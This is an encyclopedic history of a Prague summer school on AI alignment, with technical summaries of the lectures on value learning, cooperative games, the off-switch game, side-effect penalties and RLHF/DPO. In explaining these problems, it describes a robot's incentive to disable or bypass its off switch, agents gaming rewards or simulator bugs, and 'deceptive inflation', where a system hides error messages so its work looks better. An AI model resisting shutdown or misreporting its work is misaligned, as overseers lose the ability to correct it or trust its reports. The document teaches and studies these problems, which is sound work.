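# The Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague, 2018 to 2024

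## What the school is and how it began in Prague

The Human-aligned AI Summer School (HAAISS) is a short academic summer school in Prague on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. It first met in August 2018. The fourth school took place in July 2024, and in May 2026 the organisers announced a sixth.

A school lasts three or four days. Participants attend lectures, some of them in series on a single topic, as well as expert panels and smaller workshops and discussion groups. They also have time to talk informally and sketch out research projects. In *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* (2024), the organisers put teaching approaches and frameworks ahead of presenting new results, whereas people at a research conference usually present finished work to colleagues who already know the methods. Almost the same wording appears in *Apply now to Human-Aligned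 AI Summer School 2026* and in Privacy Salon's *Human-aligned AI Summer School*, an undated calendar entry that fits the 2022 school, so the aim has probably changed little since then.

The school is intended for doctoral students, researchers who want to learn about alignment, people working on machine learning outside universities, and talented students. Privacy Salon's calendar entry says participants should already understand deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). It also recommends some familiarity with three ideas from alignment research. Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective but misses its purpose. Instrumental goals are intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any final aim. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model.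 In *Learning by doing AI Safety workshop*, an invitation to an introductory long weekend at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, the host advised anyone who wanted something more advanced to apply to the school in Prague.

The school teaches a problem that arises from how people train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Writing one is easy for the board game Go, which ends in a win or a loss, but running a business has no such ready-made score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) places the objective of such a task in the user's intentions, which the system can access only indirectly. The paper compares two kinds of surprising behaviour. One is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, and it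 changed the course of the game. The other is exploiting a bug in the simulator to earn reward. Both score well, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish the brilliant solution from the degenerate one. To do that, the system needs some grasp of what its user wants. Inferring this from what people do or say is called value learning, which was among the subjects of the 2018 lectures.

### The first school

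The school grew out of the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA). Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others with limited time and money. Members of the local community around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, set up CZEA in the second half of 2016. Its first large project was a conference in Prague that year with 122 participants, and by the end of it CZEA had grown from three founders to fifteen members.

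CZEA first tried to organise an AI safety event in the summer of 2017, but the attempt failed. It had planned a workshop on university premises that would bring together researchers working on the safety of very capable future systems and academics working on nearer-term problems such as adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs altered to make a model err. CZEA struggled to find an academic partner. Some senior researchers were interested, but they had their own grants and research groups to manage. Meanwhile, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley organisation that teaches reasoning techniques, became available for a workshop in Europe, and Jan Kulveit, one of CZEA's main organisers, shifted the effort to that workshop.

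The detour into running workshops seems to have helped CZEA. CFAR's staff did all the teaching at the two workshops, which drew 60 participants from many countries, and the Czech volunteers handled everything else. By the end of 2017, CZEA had a team that had run international events together, and a grant from a foreign donor then let it hire a full-time coordinator.

In its strategy for 2018, the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) returned to the idea, now as a "Summer School of AGI Safety" for Czech and foreign participants. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. CZEA reasoned that the field was so young, and had so few institutions, that beginners mostly had to learn the basics "without textbooks or teachers". A school could get people with a general quantitative education, such as mathematicians, computer scientists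 and philosophers, into research faster. CZEA expected the school to be its biggest research initiative of the year, but it would depend on money and on how much time members could give. CZEA estimated that it would need 500,000 Czech crowns for all of its projects that year.

The strategy also argues for Prague. Czech salaries were too low for a local movement to achieve much by donating, but low local costs made research and events cheap. A conference or workshop with European reach cost significantly less there than in Berlin or London. Prague had good flight connections to Britain, and much of Germany was within four or five hours by road.

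The strategy does not use the name "Human-aligned AI Summer School", but the identification is fairly safe. In a report from the same year on AI Safety Camp, Linda Linsefors and a co-author mention CZEA organising a school of that name in Prague in August. AI Safety Camp is a separate programme in which small teams do their own alignment research.

Vardanian's *Building AI Safely*, a personal blog post with an interview from before the school and notes added in 2025, gives the dates as 2 to 5 August 2018. No second source confirms them. One attendee, writing a few days after the event, put the talks at about fifteen hours in total but gave no dates. The *September 2018 Newsletter* (2018) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, confirms that the school took place, as it mentions that MIRI had spoken there.

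The organisers lacked an academic partner in 2017 but had found one for the 2018 school, since one of them mentioned university backing in a discussion after the event. The names of the university and department are missing from the record, as is the building where the school was held. Later schools have a known link with Charles University, but that is not evidence about the 2018 school.

### A school and a camp

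Two months later, from 4 to 14 October 2018, CZEA helped run AI Safety Camp in Prague. The two events shared many organisers and participants, and people confused them. One attendee's write-up of the summer school had "camp" in its title until an organiser asked for a correction.

The best surviving description of the 2018 format is the organiser's explanation. The school followed the pattern of an academic summer school, with talks, coffee breaks, social events and a structured programme, and it usually gave participants no substantial time for their own research. The camp gave participants a great deal of time for research but had very little programme, no talks by senior researchers, no coffee breaks and no university behind it.

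Linsefors and the co-author made the same distinction when describing the camp, which they said "is not a summer school". It has no teachers, although teams may write to experienced advisers. They report that at the first camp, on Gran Canaria in April 2018, five teams formed around topics the participants had proposed. The teams prepared online for roughly six weeks and then spent ten days together. Most of the timetable was marked "team research", with a day and a half off and sessions to help teams that had got stuck. The teams presented their results on the last full day. For the Prague edition, groups of three to five were to study online for about seven weeks and aim to produce a paper, a long blog post or a body of code.

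The camp and the school were both responses to a shortage of teachers. The camp's founders complained that few experts had time to train newcomers, and CZEA that newcomers had no one to teach them. The camp needed fewer experts because participants taught and supported each other. The school brought a handful of experts together for a few days to teach all the participants at once.

The camp and the school also wanted different participants. The camp took people who already accepted that alignment mattered, and Linsefors and the co-author thought that trying to win over researchers from neighbouring fields would not fit well with it. The school could take someone like Vardanian, who developed high-performance software for machine learning. Before leaving for Prague, he told an interviewer that the dates suited another trip and that he did not fear a strong AI would enslave everyone. He was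 more worried about what states and businesses would do with weaker systems. He may not have been typical of the school's participants, but he would have been unusual at the camp.

The 2018 organiser thought some mixture of the two formats might be worth trying one day. Later schools have moved only a little in that direction. They offer project brainstorming, but lectures and workshops still make up the programme.

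### Organisers and host bodies

No list of the people who ran the 2018 school survives. The Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) organised the school, and Kulveit is the person most clearly connected to it. He published a history of the association in March 2018, five months before the school. CZEA's group page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, lists him as its organiser and mentions several AI safety projects. Kulveit's profile lists the summer school among his projects, along with the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a workshop for mathematically talented school students.

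By 2019 he was a senior research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and CFAR's *August Newsletter* describes him as running ESPR, which had just become a separate non-profit. He later returned to Prague to lead Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), a research group at Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study, according to the staff page of PAIR, a summer programme on AI and reasoning for young people.

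In May 2026, Anna Gajdová, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Vojta Kovařík announced that year's school together with Kulveit. Gajdová studied mathematics, wrote a thesis on complex networks and was a camp director at PAIR in 2024. Gavenčiak is a researcher at ACS interested in game theory and bounded rationality, the study of how agents decide with limited information and computing power. Before that he worked on algorithms and graph theory, and he was an active member of CZEA. Kovařík came to alignment from mathematical analysis and the theory of games in which players cannot see everything. Any of the three may have helped in 2018, but the 2026 announcement is not evidence that they did.

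The school's hosts also changed. Privacy Salon's entry lists the Center for Theoretical Study as the location, so the center first appears with the third school if the entry is indeed from 2022. CZEA received the grant for the third school. The grants for 2024 and 2025 went to Epistea, a Czech non-profit association whose name first appears alongside the school's in 2019.

### The second school and the gap after it

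The little information available about the 2019 school comes from an advertisement for another event. *Epistea Summer Experiment* invited people to a week of group rationality exercises in the countryside near Prague, starting on 28 July 2019. On whether the week would clash with the "Human-Aligned AI event", the organisers said they had planned it so that people could attend both. This places a school in the summer of 2019 and suggests that its organisers and Epistea's at least compared dates. It is unclear which event came first.

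The organisers' numbering supports the view that a second school took place, which an advertisement published in advance cannot prove. They count the 2022 school as the third, which leaves exactly one between it and the 2018 school. The summer of 2019 is the only date on record for that school, and its exact days, speakers and topics are unknown.

The same numbering rules out a school in 2020 and in 2021. The organisers' reason for the pause is not on record.

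The next record of the school is from May 2022, when Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 226*, a weekly notice on a widely read blog, invited applications by 19 June for a three-day school in Prague in August. This time the organisers also wanted researchers from other disciplines, and the calendar entry by Privacy Salon gives evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and statistical mechanics as examples. The entry is listed between events on 31 July and 5 August, so the school probably began in early August. There was no school in 2023, and the fourth ran for four days in July 2024.

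| Year | Edition | Dates | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | First | 2–5 August | Vardanian |
| 2019 | Second | Summer; exact days unknown | *Epistea Summer Experiment* |
| 2020–2021 | None | – | – |
| 2022 | Third | August, three days | Astral Codex Ten |
| 2023 | None | – | – |
| 2024 | Fourth | 17–20 July | *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* |

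## What the first school taught in 2018

The fullest account of the 2018 lectures is the attendee's write-up, *Human-Aligned AI Summer School: A Summary*. The attendee wrote it from memory, called it incomplete and apologised for leaving out some talks. It mentions four speakers, Daniel Filan, Abram Demski, Daniel Braun and Victoria Krakovna. Others may have spoken, but no programme or full speaker list is on record.

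A second source, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley (CHAI, 2018), reported that Filan spoke to about 30 students about inverse reinforcement learning, its cooperative version, hierarchical reinforcement learning and an online textbook on modelling agents, and that he sat on a panel. It gave the dates as 2 to 5 August, as Vardanian did.

The attendee gave most ideas only a line or two. The papers behind the talks explain how they work.

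### Inferring values from behaviour

Filan's lecture on value learning used alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between ambitious and narrow value learning. Ambitious value learning tries to learn people's preferences over long-term outcomes, while narrow value learning tries to learn only their subgoals and the things they value as means to other ends.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the main technique for both. It looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward, and a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm receives all of this except the reward, and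 a record of what somebody did.

Many reward functions fit the same record of behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. The lecture covered two ways of choosing among these functions.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives each candidate reward function a prior probability, then raises the probability of those under which the person's behaviour was likely. This requires a model of how people choose. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. If β is 1 and one action's Q is one unit higher than another's, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the first action.

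Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning applies an exponential rule to whole paths:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of the path)

The reward is usually a weighted sum of features, such as distance travelled or tolls paid. The method searches for weights that reproduce the features of the observed paths and otherwise assumes as little as possible.

The attendee wrote that the Bayesian form does not work in practice, because it requires solving a new decision process for each of many candidate rewards. The maximum-entropy form did better, partly because its integrals are easier to approximate. The attendee's judgment of the Bayesian form is too harsh for small problems, since Filan himself had just published experiments with it.

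The lecture also covered reasons not to do value learning. The methods were inefficient, and other problems might be more urgent. The true reward might not be among the candidates, in which case it could not be learned from any amount of data. Outside toy problems, it is often unclear what counts as an action. In a football match, for example, it could be a kick, a pass or a whole attack. The inferred reward also depends heavily on the model of human rationality, an objection that two other talks discussed.

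### People who cannot work everything out

Braun spoke about bounded rationality. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with the search for the longest straw in a heap. Anyone can measure every straw if there are only five, but if the heap is vast and disordered, it makes sense to pick straws at random until one is long enough.

An obvious way to formalise this is to subtract the cost of thinking from the value of the result and maximise the difference. But that is another optimisation problem, typically harder than the first, and solving it has a cost of its own, which calls for a further subtraction, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress by treating deliberation as a search that runs out of resources at a point the agent cannot foresee. The agent draws at random from a reference set B until it hits a target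 set A. If A makes up an eighth of B, this takes eight draws on average. The decision complexity is

C(A|B) = −(1/α) log P(A|B)

or the logarithm of the expected number of draws, divided by a constant α. The logarithm follows from a few requirements, chiefly that likelier targets cost less and that narrowing a choice in two stages costs as much as doing it in one.

Deliberation turns the agent's initial choice probabilities Q into final ones P. A bounded agent picks the P that maximises

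F(P) = Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The first sum is expected utility and the second is the information penalty for moving away from Q. If an agent chooses between two options worth 1 and 0, with no initial leaning towards either, and α is close to 0, the penalty on thinking is so large that it picks the better option only about half the time. It does so 73 per cent of the time at α = 1 and more than 99 per cent at α = 5.

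These are the Boltzmann probabilities again, with α in place of β. So the exponential rule, besides being a convenient guess about people, is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent and can deliberate only a limited amount. The formula is also used well outside alignment. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) traces it through game theory, the economics of inattention, and entropy regularisation, which keeps a learning system's choices varied during training.

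One weakness is that a single number, β, has to represent every limit on a person's thinking. Filan's talk on planning dealt with a limit that β does not capture. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) describe a person choosing whether to walk or take a taxi across a city. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might be fastest, but the person never thinks of it. An algorithm that assumes the person compared every route may conclude that they enjoy riding in taxis. Lowering β would not help much, because the person's mistake is systematic.

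Their remedy uses "options" from hierarchical reinforcement learning. An option is a ready-made skill: a policy, the states in which it can start, and a rule for when it stops. In the model, people choose between options with Boltzmann probabilities, so the exponential rule still applies, but to options rather than individual steps. An observer sees only the individual steps, so the algorithm has to add up the probabilities of every sequence of options that could have produced them.

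Cundy and Filan tested the algorithm on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 cells, with about 6.7 million possible reward functions. It stayed accurate where the standard Bayesian method failed, even with only a weak prior about which skills the driver had. They also used records of Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to another. Allowing for hierarchy made the algorithm much better at predicting which article a player was trying to reach. However, it can require a lot of computation, because the number of option sequences can grow exponentially with the number of states.

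### Cooperative games and the off switch

Even with a perfect model of human planning, the learner only watches. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two problems with this. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot may learn to want coffee itself when it should fetch coffee for its owner. The second is that an expert working efficiently is a poor teacher, because a good teacher slows down, explains, and shows where the spare coffee is.

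"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" replaces observation with a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though their objectives don't include teaching or learning.

In their example, a human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51, two staples are worth 1.02 and a mixed pair 1.00, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then infer that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead gives up 0.02 by making the mixed pair, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

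In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward settings, demonstrations designed to teach also outperformed expert demonstrations on every measure. An algorithm that assumes its user is just performing the task expertly will therefore misinterpret a user who is trying to teach it.

Solving such games took a lot of computation. Two months before the school, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Researchers still work on the approach, mostly under the name of assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies it to an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant outperformed ones trained by imitation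 or by standard reinforcement learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version that guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best achievable value. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more if two particular complexity classes are different, as most theorists believe.

Filan's lecture also covered a smaller, related game. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot achieve anything once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when that reason disappears. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to stop it. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +2 to the human with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which value is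 correct.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +2 | −3 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Waiting is best because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Whenever the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

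The value of waiting depends on the human's competence. If the human decides wrongly in a fraction ε of cases, waiting is worth 1.2 − 2.4ε, so the advantage is gone when the human does no better than a coin toss. A confident robot has less reason to wait. If it believes the action is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 1.75. Waiting is worth 1.90 with a perfect human but only about 1.70 with one who errs a tenth of the time, and in that case the robot does better to bypass the switch. Sometimes bypassing it is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off.

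Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless to them. In the model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

Later papers relaxed the assumptions of the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any kind of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who cannot see everything.

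### Probability and value

The robot in the off-switch game has separate probabilities and utilities. In his first talk, Demski, a researcher at MIRI, questioned how separate the two are.

Leonard Savage's decision theory assigns probabilities to states of the world and utilities to consequences, which it treats as different kinds of thing. Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied axioms, assigns both to the same possibilities. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* treats the difference between the theories as technically minor if the consequences include everything the agent cares about. But under the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms, an agent's preferences may not determine which part of them reflects belief and which reflects value.

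Demski pictures each event as an arrow. Its horizontal length is the event's probability, and its height is the probability multiplied by the utility. The steeper the arrow, the better the event. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle keeps their order, so the preferences stay the same, but every probability and utility changes. The only restriction is that no probability may become negative.

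In his example, a traveller can go left or right in one of two equally likely worlds. In the first, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right to bandits (−1). In the second, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right to a pleasant village (+0.5). Left averages 0.25 and right averages −0.25. If the traveller is also equally likely to take either path, a turn of 30 degrees changes those averages to about 0.97 and 0.29, so left is still better. But a traveller who goes left now has a probability of about 75 per cent of being in the world with the swamp, even though nothing in the story connects the choice of path to the world.

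This was the "magic correlation" that confused the attendee and several other listeners, who asked Demski what the talk meant. The attendee took it as a challenge to designs for agents that rely on Bayesian updating. The choice of description makes no difference to what the traveller does, but it matters more to an observer who hopes to infer values from behaviour, because the same preferences fit both descriptions. Demski later said that much of his point was that an agent can have an expected value for every event without an underlying utility function. One reader disagreed, replying that people do seem to consider separately how good an outcome is and how likely it is. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the framework to agents that refine their values as well as their beliefs.

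Demski's second talk was about embedded agents. Standard theory places the agent outside the environment it acts on, but a real agent is part of the world it has to reason about. The only example the attendee recorded was naturalized induction, the problem of how such an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains it. *Alignment Newsletter 31* later announced daily posts on the Alignment Forum from three new series, including written introductions to embedded agency and value learning.

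### Side effects

A designer who writes a reward function by hand will probably leave something out. Filan's lecture described one safeguard, inverse reward design, in which the system treats the reward as evidence of what the designer meant and remains uncertain about situations the designer may not have considered. A cautious system then avoids those situations. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that the method assumes the reward was right in the training environment.

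Krakovna, of the AI laboratory DeepMind, lectured on a different safeguard, a penalty for unnecessary change. Her standard example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the way. The reward mentions only the far side of the room, so the robot may knock the vase over to save a step. Under the penalty, the system receives at every step

task reward − β × (deviation from a baseline)

The weight β should be large enough that the robot goes around the vase, but small enough that the robot will still break eggs when asked to make an omelette.

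If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent is penalized for every change, including changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it. The inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so an agent with this baseline leaves it alone.

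But the inaction baseline can encourage an agent to undo a good action. For example, an agent might be rewarded once for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase is penalized as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

Relative reachability is a way of measuring the deviation. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is γ^N, where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor. It is 0 if there is no way to get there. (With chance events, R is an expected value.) For the current state s and the baseline state s′, the penalty is

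d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

with the sum running over all |S| possible states x. It is the average loss of reachability, and gains do not count.

An example world has two states, vase intact and vase broken, with γ set to 0.99. From "intact", the agent can reach "intact" with value 1 and "broken" in one step with value 0.99. From "broken", it can reach "broken" with value 1 but cannot reach "intact". If the agent breaks a vase that would have stayed whole, it loses 1 on "intact" and nothing on "broken", so the penalty, which is the average of the two losses, is 0.5. If it rescues a vase that would have broken, it loses only 0.01 on "broken", and the penalty is 0.005.

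The second penalty is a hundred times smaller, but the agent receives its reward for the rescue only once and incurs the 0.005 penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. If the agent loses nothing by putting the vase back, that penalty is enough to make it do so. In the experiments, the agent with this measure, this discount and the inaction baseline did put the vase back, even though Krakovna and colleagues had tuned β for the best performance. Without discounting, "broken" is fully reachable from "intact", so the penalty is zero and the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. The attendee recorded relative reachability as the answer to the undoing problem, but only the undiscounted form solves it.

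Relative reachability clearly improved on an older measure, which depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. The older measure gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In a test where the agent had to push a box out of its way, relative reachability stopped it from jamming the box in a corner for good, but the older measure did not.

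After the school, Krakovna and colleagues added a stepwise baseline, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had skipped only that action. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the baseline includes an intact vase, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. This version passed the sushi, vase and box tests. But by 2021 Krakovna had turned against it, as she told Filan on his podcast, AXRP (2021). Her counterexample is an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes an open door, so the agent is penalised for closing it, even though people would want it to undo that effect. She now thought that the reward function should mostly be what prevents the bad kind of undoing, by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is whole rather than once for the rescue.

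The exact measure is also feasible only in tiny worlds, because it compares every pair of states. Doing nothing can itself cause harm, since a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published some months after the school, Krakovna also asks whether measuring side effects is useful if an agent can learn to avoid them from human feedback. In the interview she agreed that a useful measure probably cannot ignore human preferences, so some of the work of value learning would still be needed. But she thought it might help to keep the penalty as a separate part of the reward that people can inspect.

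Her next method was based on the idea that side effects matter because people may later want to do other things in the same room. The agent earns extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, but only tasks that would have been possible if it had done nothing. When nothing in the environment is random, this is equivalent to relative reachability. She told Filan that she had not found a satisfactory definition for environments involving chance, such as one where the customer might or might not turn up to eat the sushi.

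## The 2022 and 2024 schools: topics and speakers

The third school, held in August 2022, is poorly documented. Its length is given as three days in the notice inviting applications, but as four in the description of the school's grant. Privacy Salon gives the address as 7 Břehová in Prague 1. The organisers evidently published a programme, because in 2024 they pointed applicants to the previous school's as an example. No copy of that programme is on record, nor is a list of speakers.

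PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a programme that brings researchers from other sciences into alignment, gave the only talk whose subject is known. It ran its first summer fellowship that year and held a retreat near Prague next to the school. The talk covered the strategies researchers use to learn about alignment and the assumptions behind PIBBSS's own. PIBBSS mentions it in one line, along with a talk on the same subject at EAGx Prague, an effective altruism conference, but doesn't name the speaker or describe the argument.

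The argument probably resembled that of *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment*, a series of essays on the same questions. PIBBSS describes the ideas in the series as coming almost directly out of its work. In 2022, researchers worried about very capable future systems had none to experiment on, so they needed to learn about them indirectly. One essay describes three ways to do this. Tinkering means building and testing things with existing AI systems. Idealisation means reasoning about a simplified, perfect agent, like those in decision theory. "Intelligence-in-the-wild" means studying brains, animals, markets and other natural systems that already behave intelligently, for principles that would also hold for AI. The essay calls this last strategy a bet, because researchers must commit to it before knowing whether it will work, and suggests that a field should spread its bets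 as an investor does.

PIBBSS's approach of studying intelligence in the wild works only if natural and artificial systems have enough in common, and the 2022 fellowship was a small test of that. About half of the projects were on the theory of agency, complex systems and digital minds, and the organisers thought roughly half of those made progress. Projects that tried to apply other sciences to present-day machine learning had more trouble. A decision theorist already shares much of the vocabulary of people who work on agency, but a biologist who wants to explain something about deep learning first has to work out which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of training. Most of the fellows who managed this already knew machine learning. PIBBSS was assessing its own programme, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failures.

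The school was inviting the same kinds of people that summer, but it still expected everyone to understand machine learning. Judging by the fellowship, this requirement was sensible and probably hard for some of them to meet.

### Six themes for July 2024

Much more is known about the organisers' plans for the fourth school. They announced six themes, starting with an overview of the alignment problem and current approaches to it. The other five were changing how models are trained, testing how they behave, examining what happens inside them, developing a theory of agents in general, and asking whose intentions should count when there are many people and many AI systems.

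The training theme covered large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The organisers summed it up as "RLHF, DPO and beyond". RLHF and DPO are both ways of training a model on people's choices between answers.

### Learning from pairs of answers

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. This makes it fluent but not necessarily helpful, since a likely continuation of a question may be another question. Writing a reward function for a good answer is very hard, but people can often tell which of two answers is better.

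Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those choices into a reward. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person prefers answer a to answer b. A second network, the reward model, gives each answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices as well as possible through the formula

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning, and a lead of one point gives a 73 per cent chance. This is the Boltzmann rule from the 2018 lectures, applied to a choice between two options.

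The language model then practises writing answers that the reward model scores highly. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability before this stage of training, the model learns to maximise the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The second term penalises moving away from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model tends to drift towards strange texts that get high scores only because the reward model was not trained on anything like them. Braun's bounded agent in 2018 maximised the same expression, with 1/α in place of β and the agent's initial leanings in place of the original model.

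Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs but needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that the best π for the expression above is known:

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. There are far too many possible answers to compute it. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

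r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The formula for people's choices depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. That leaves a prediction of the person's choice which uses nothing but the new model and the old one. DPO trains the new model to make the recorded choices likely, by minimising

loss = −log σ( β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b)) )

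averaged over all the pairs. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, the predicted chance that a wins is 50 per cent, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of a and halves that of b. With β = 1, the predicted chance rises to 80 per cent and the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, which is closer to what people use in practice, the same change only raises the chance to about 53 per cent, so the model has to move much further from where it began to fit the same choices.

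RLHF and DPO were standard teaching material by then. LaCoCo Lab's *Alignment 2024* (2024), the timetable of a spring seminar, lists RLHF for 7 May, with a paper by Ouyang and colleagues, and DPO for a week later, with one by Rafailov and colleagues. The following week covered constitutional AI and self-alignment, which replace much of the human feedback with the model's own judgments, guided by written principles. The school's organisers did not say what "beyond" meant, but these last two would have been natural candidates.

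### Where the methods fall short

The organisers also promised to cover the shortcomings of these methods. One shortcoming of DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. If training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth, the gap is the same as in the example above, and so is the loss. The model is now less likely to give the preferred answer, and the probability lost by both answers has moved to others that nobody compared. RLHF can at least score new answers as the model produces them, although the reward model may score them wrongly.

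Both methods also treat everyone's choices as if they came from one person. If 60 people prefer a and 40 prefer b, the best-fitting lead for a is about 0.4 points. One hesitant person who chose a 60 per cent of the time would give the same lead. The model therefore cannot distinguish a mild preference from a real disagreement, in which the 40 people may have had good reasons or known more about the subject.

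CHAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024) reports a talk on this problem by Rachel Freedman, a doctoral student there. She called the difficulty of learning from several teachers the "expertise problem" and proposed that the system choose which teacher to ask. She also criticised the assumption that people always choose from a uniform set of options. The algorithm in Cundy and Filan's taxi example made a similar mistake.

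A harder problem is that people may be wrong about which answer is better. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* grants that training on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down works quite well for current models, but argues that it probably won't for superhuman ones, because people will not be able to judge their work reliably. In episode 33 of AXRP (2024), Scott Emmons discussed two problems that can arise when training rewards what the evaluator sees rather than what the system did. In deceptive inflation, a system makes its work look better than it is, for example by hiding the error messages from a program it wrote. In overjustification, it wastes effort on showing people that its work is good.

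*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, 2023) separates problems that researchers might solve within RLHF from limits of the method itself. When evaluators can't tell a good answer from a convincing one, that looks more like a limit. Collecting more of their choices between answers would not help, because they would keep making the same mistake. Switching to DPO would not help either, because it learns from the same choices.

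### Testing, looking inside, and theory

The 2024 theme on evaluations was about understanding and overseeing AI systems through their behaviour, which is necessary if training can produce a model that only looks good. Researchers give a model tasks, including some meant to provoke misbehaviour, and record what it does. These tests can show that a model is capable of behaving badly, but a good result is weaker evidence that it isn't, because a different prompt might have brought the behaviour out.

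Interpretability might help with that. Researchers look for patterns in a network's internal activity that represent particular concepts, then change those patterns to see whether the behaviour changes as expected. When a model gives a false answer, for example, they might be able to tell whether it had represented the true one. The organisers combined interpretability with the "science of deep learning", which studies why training produces the networks it does.

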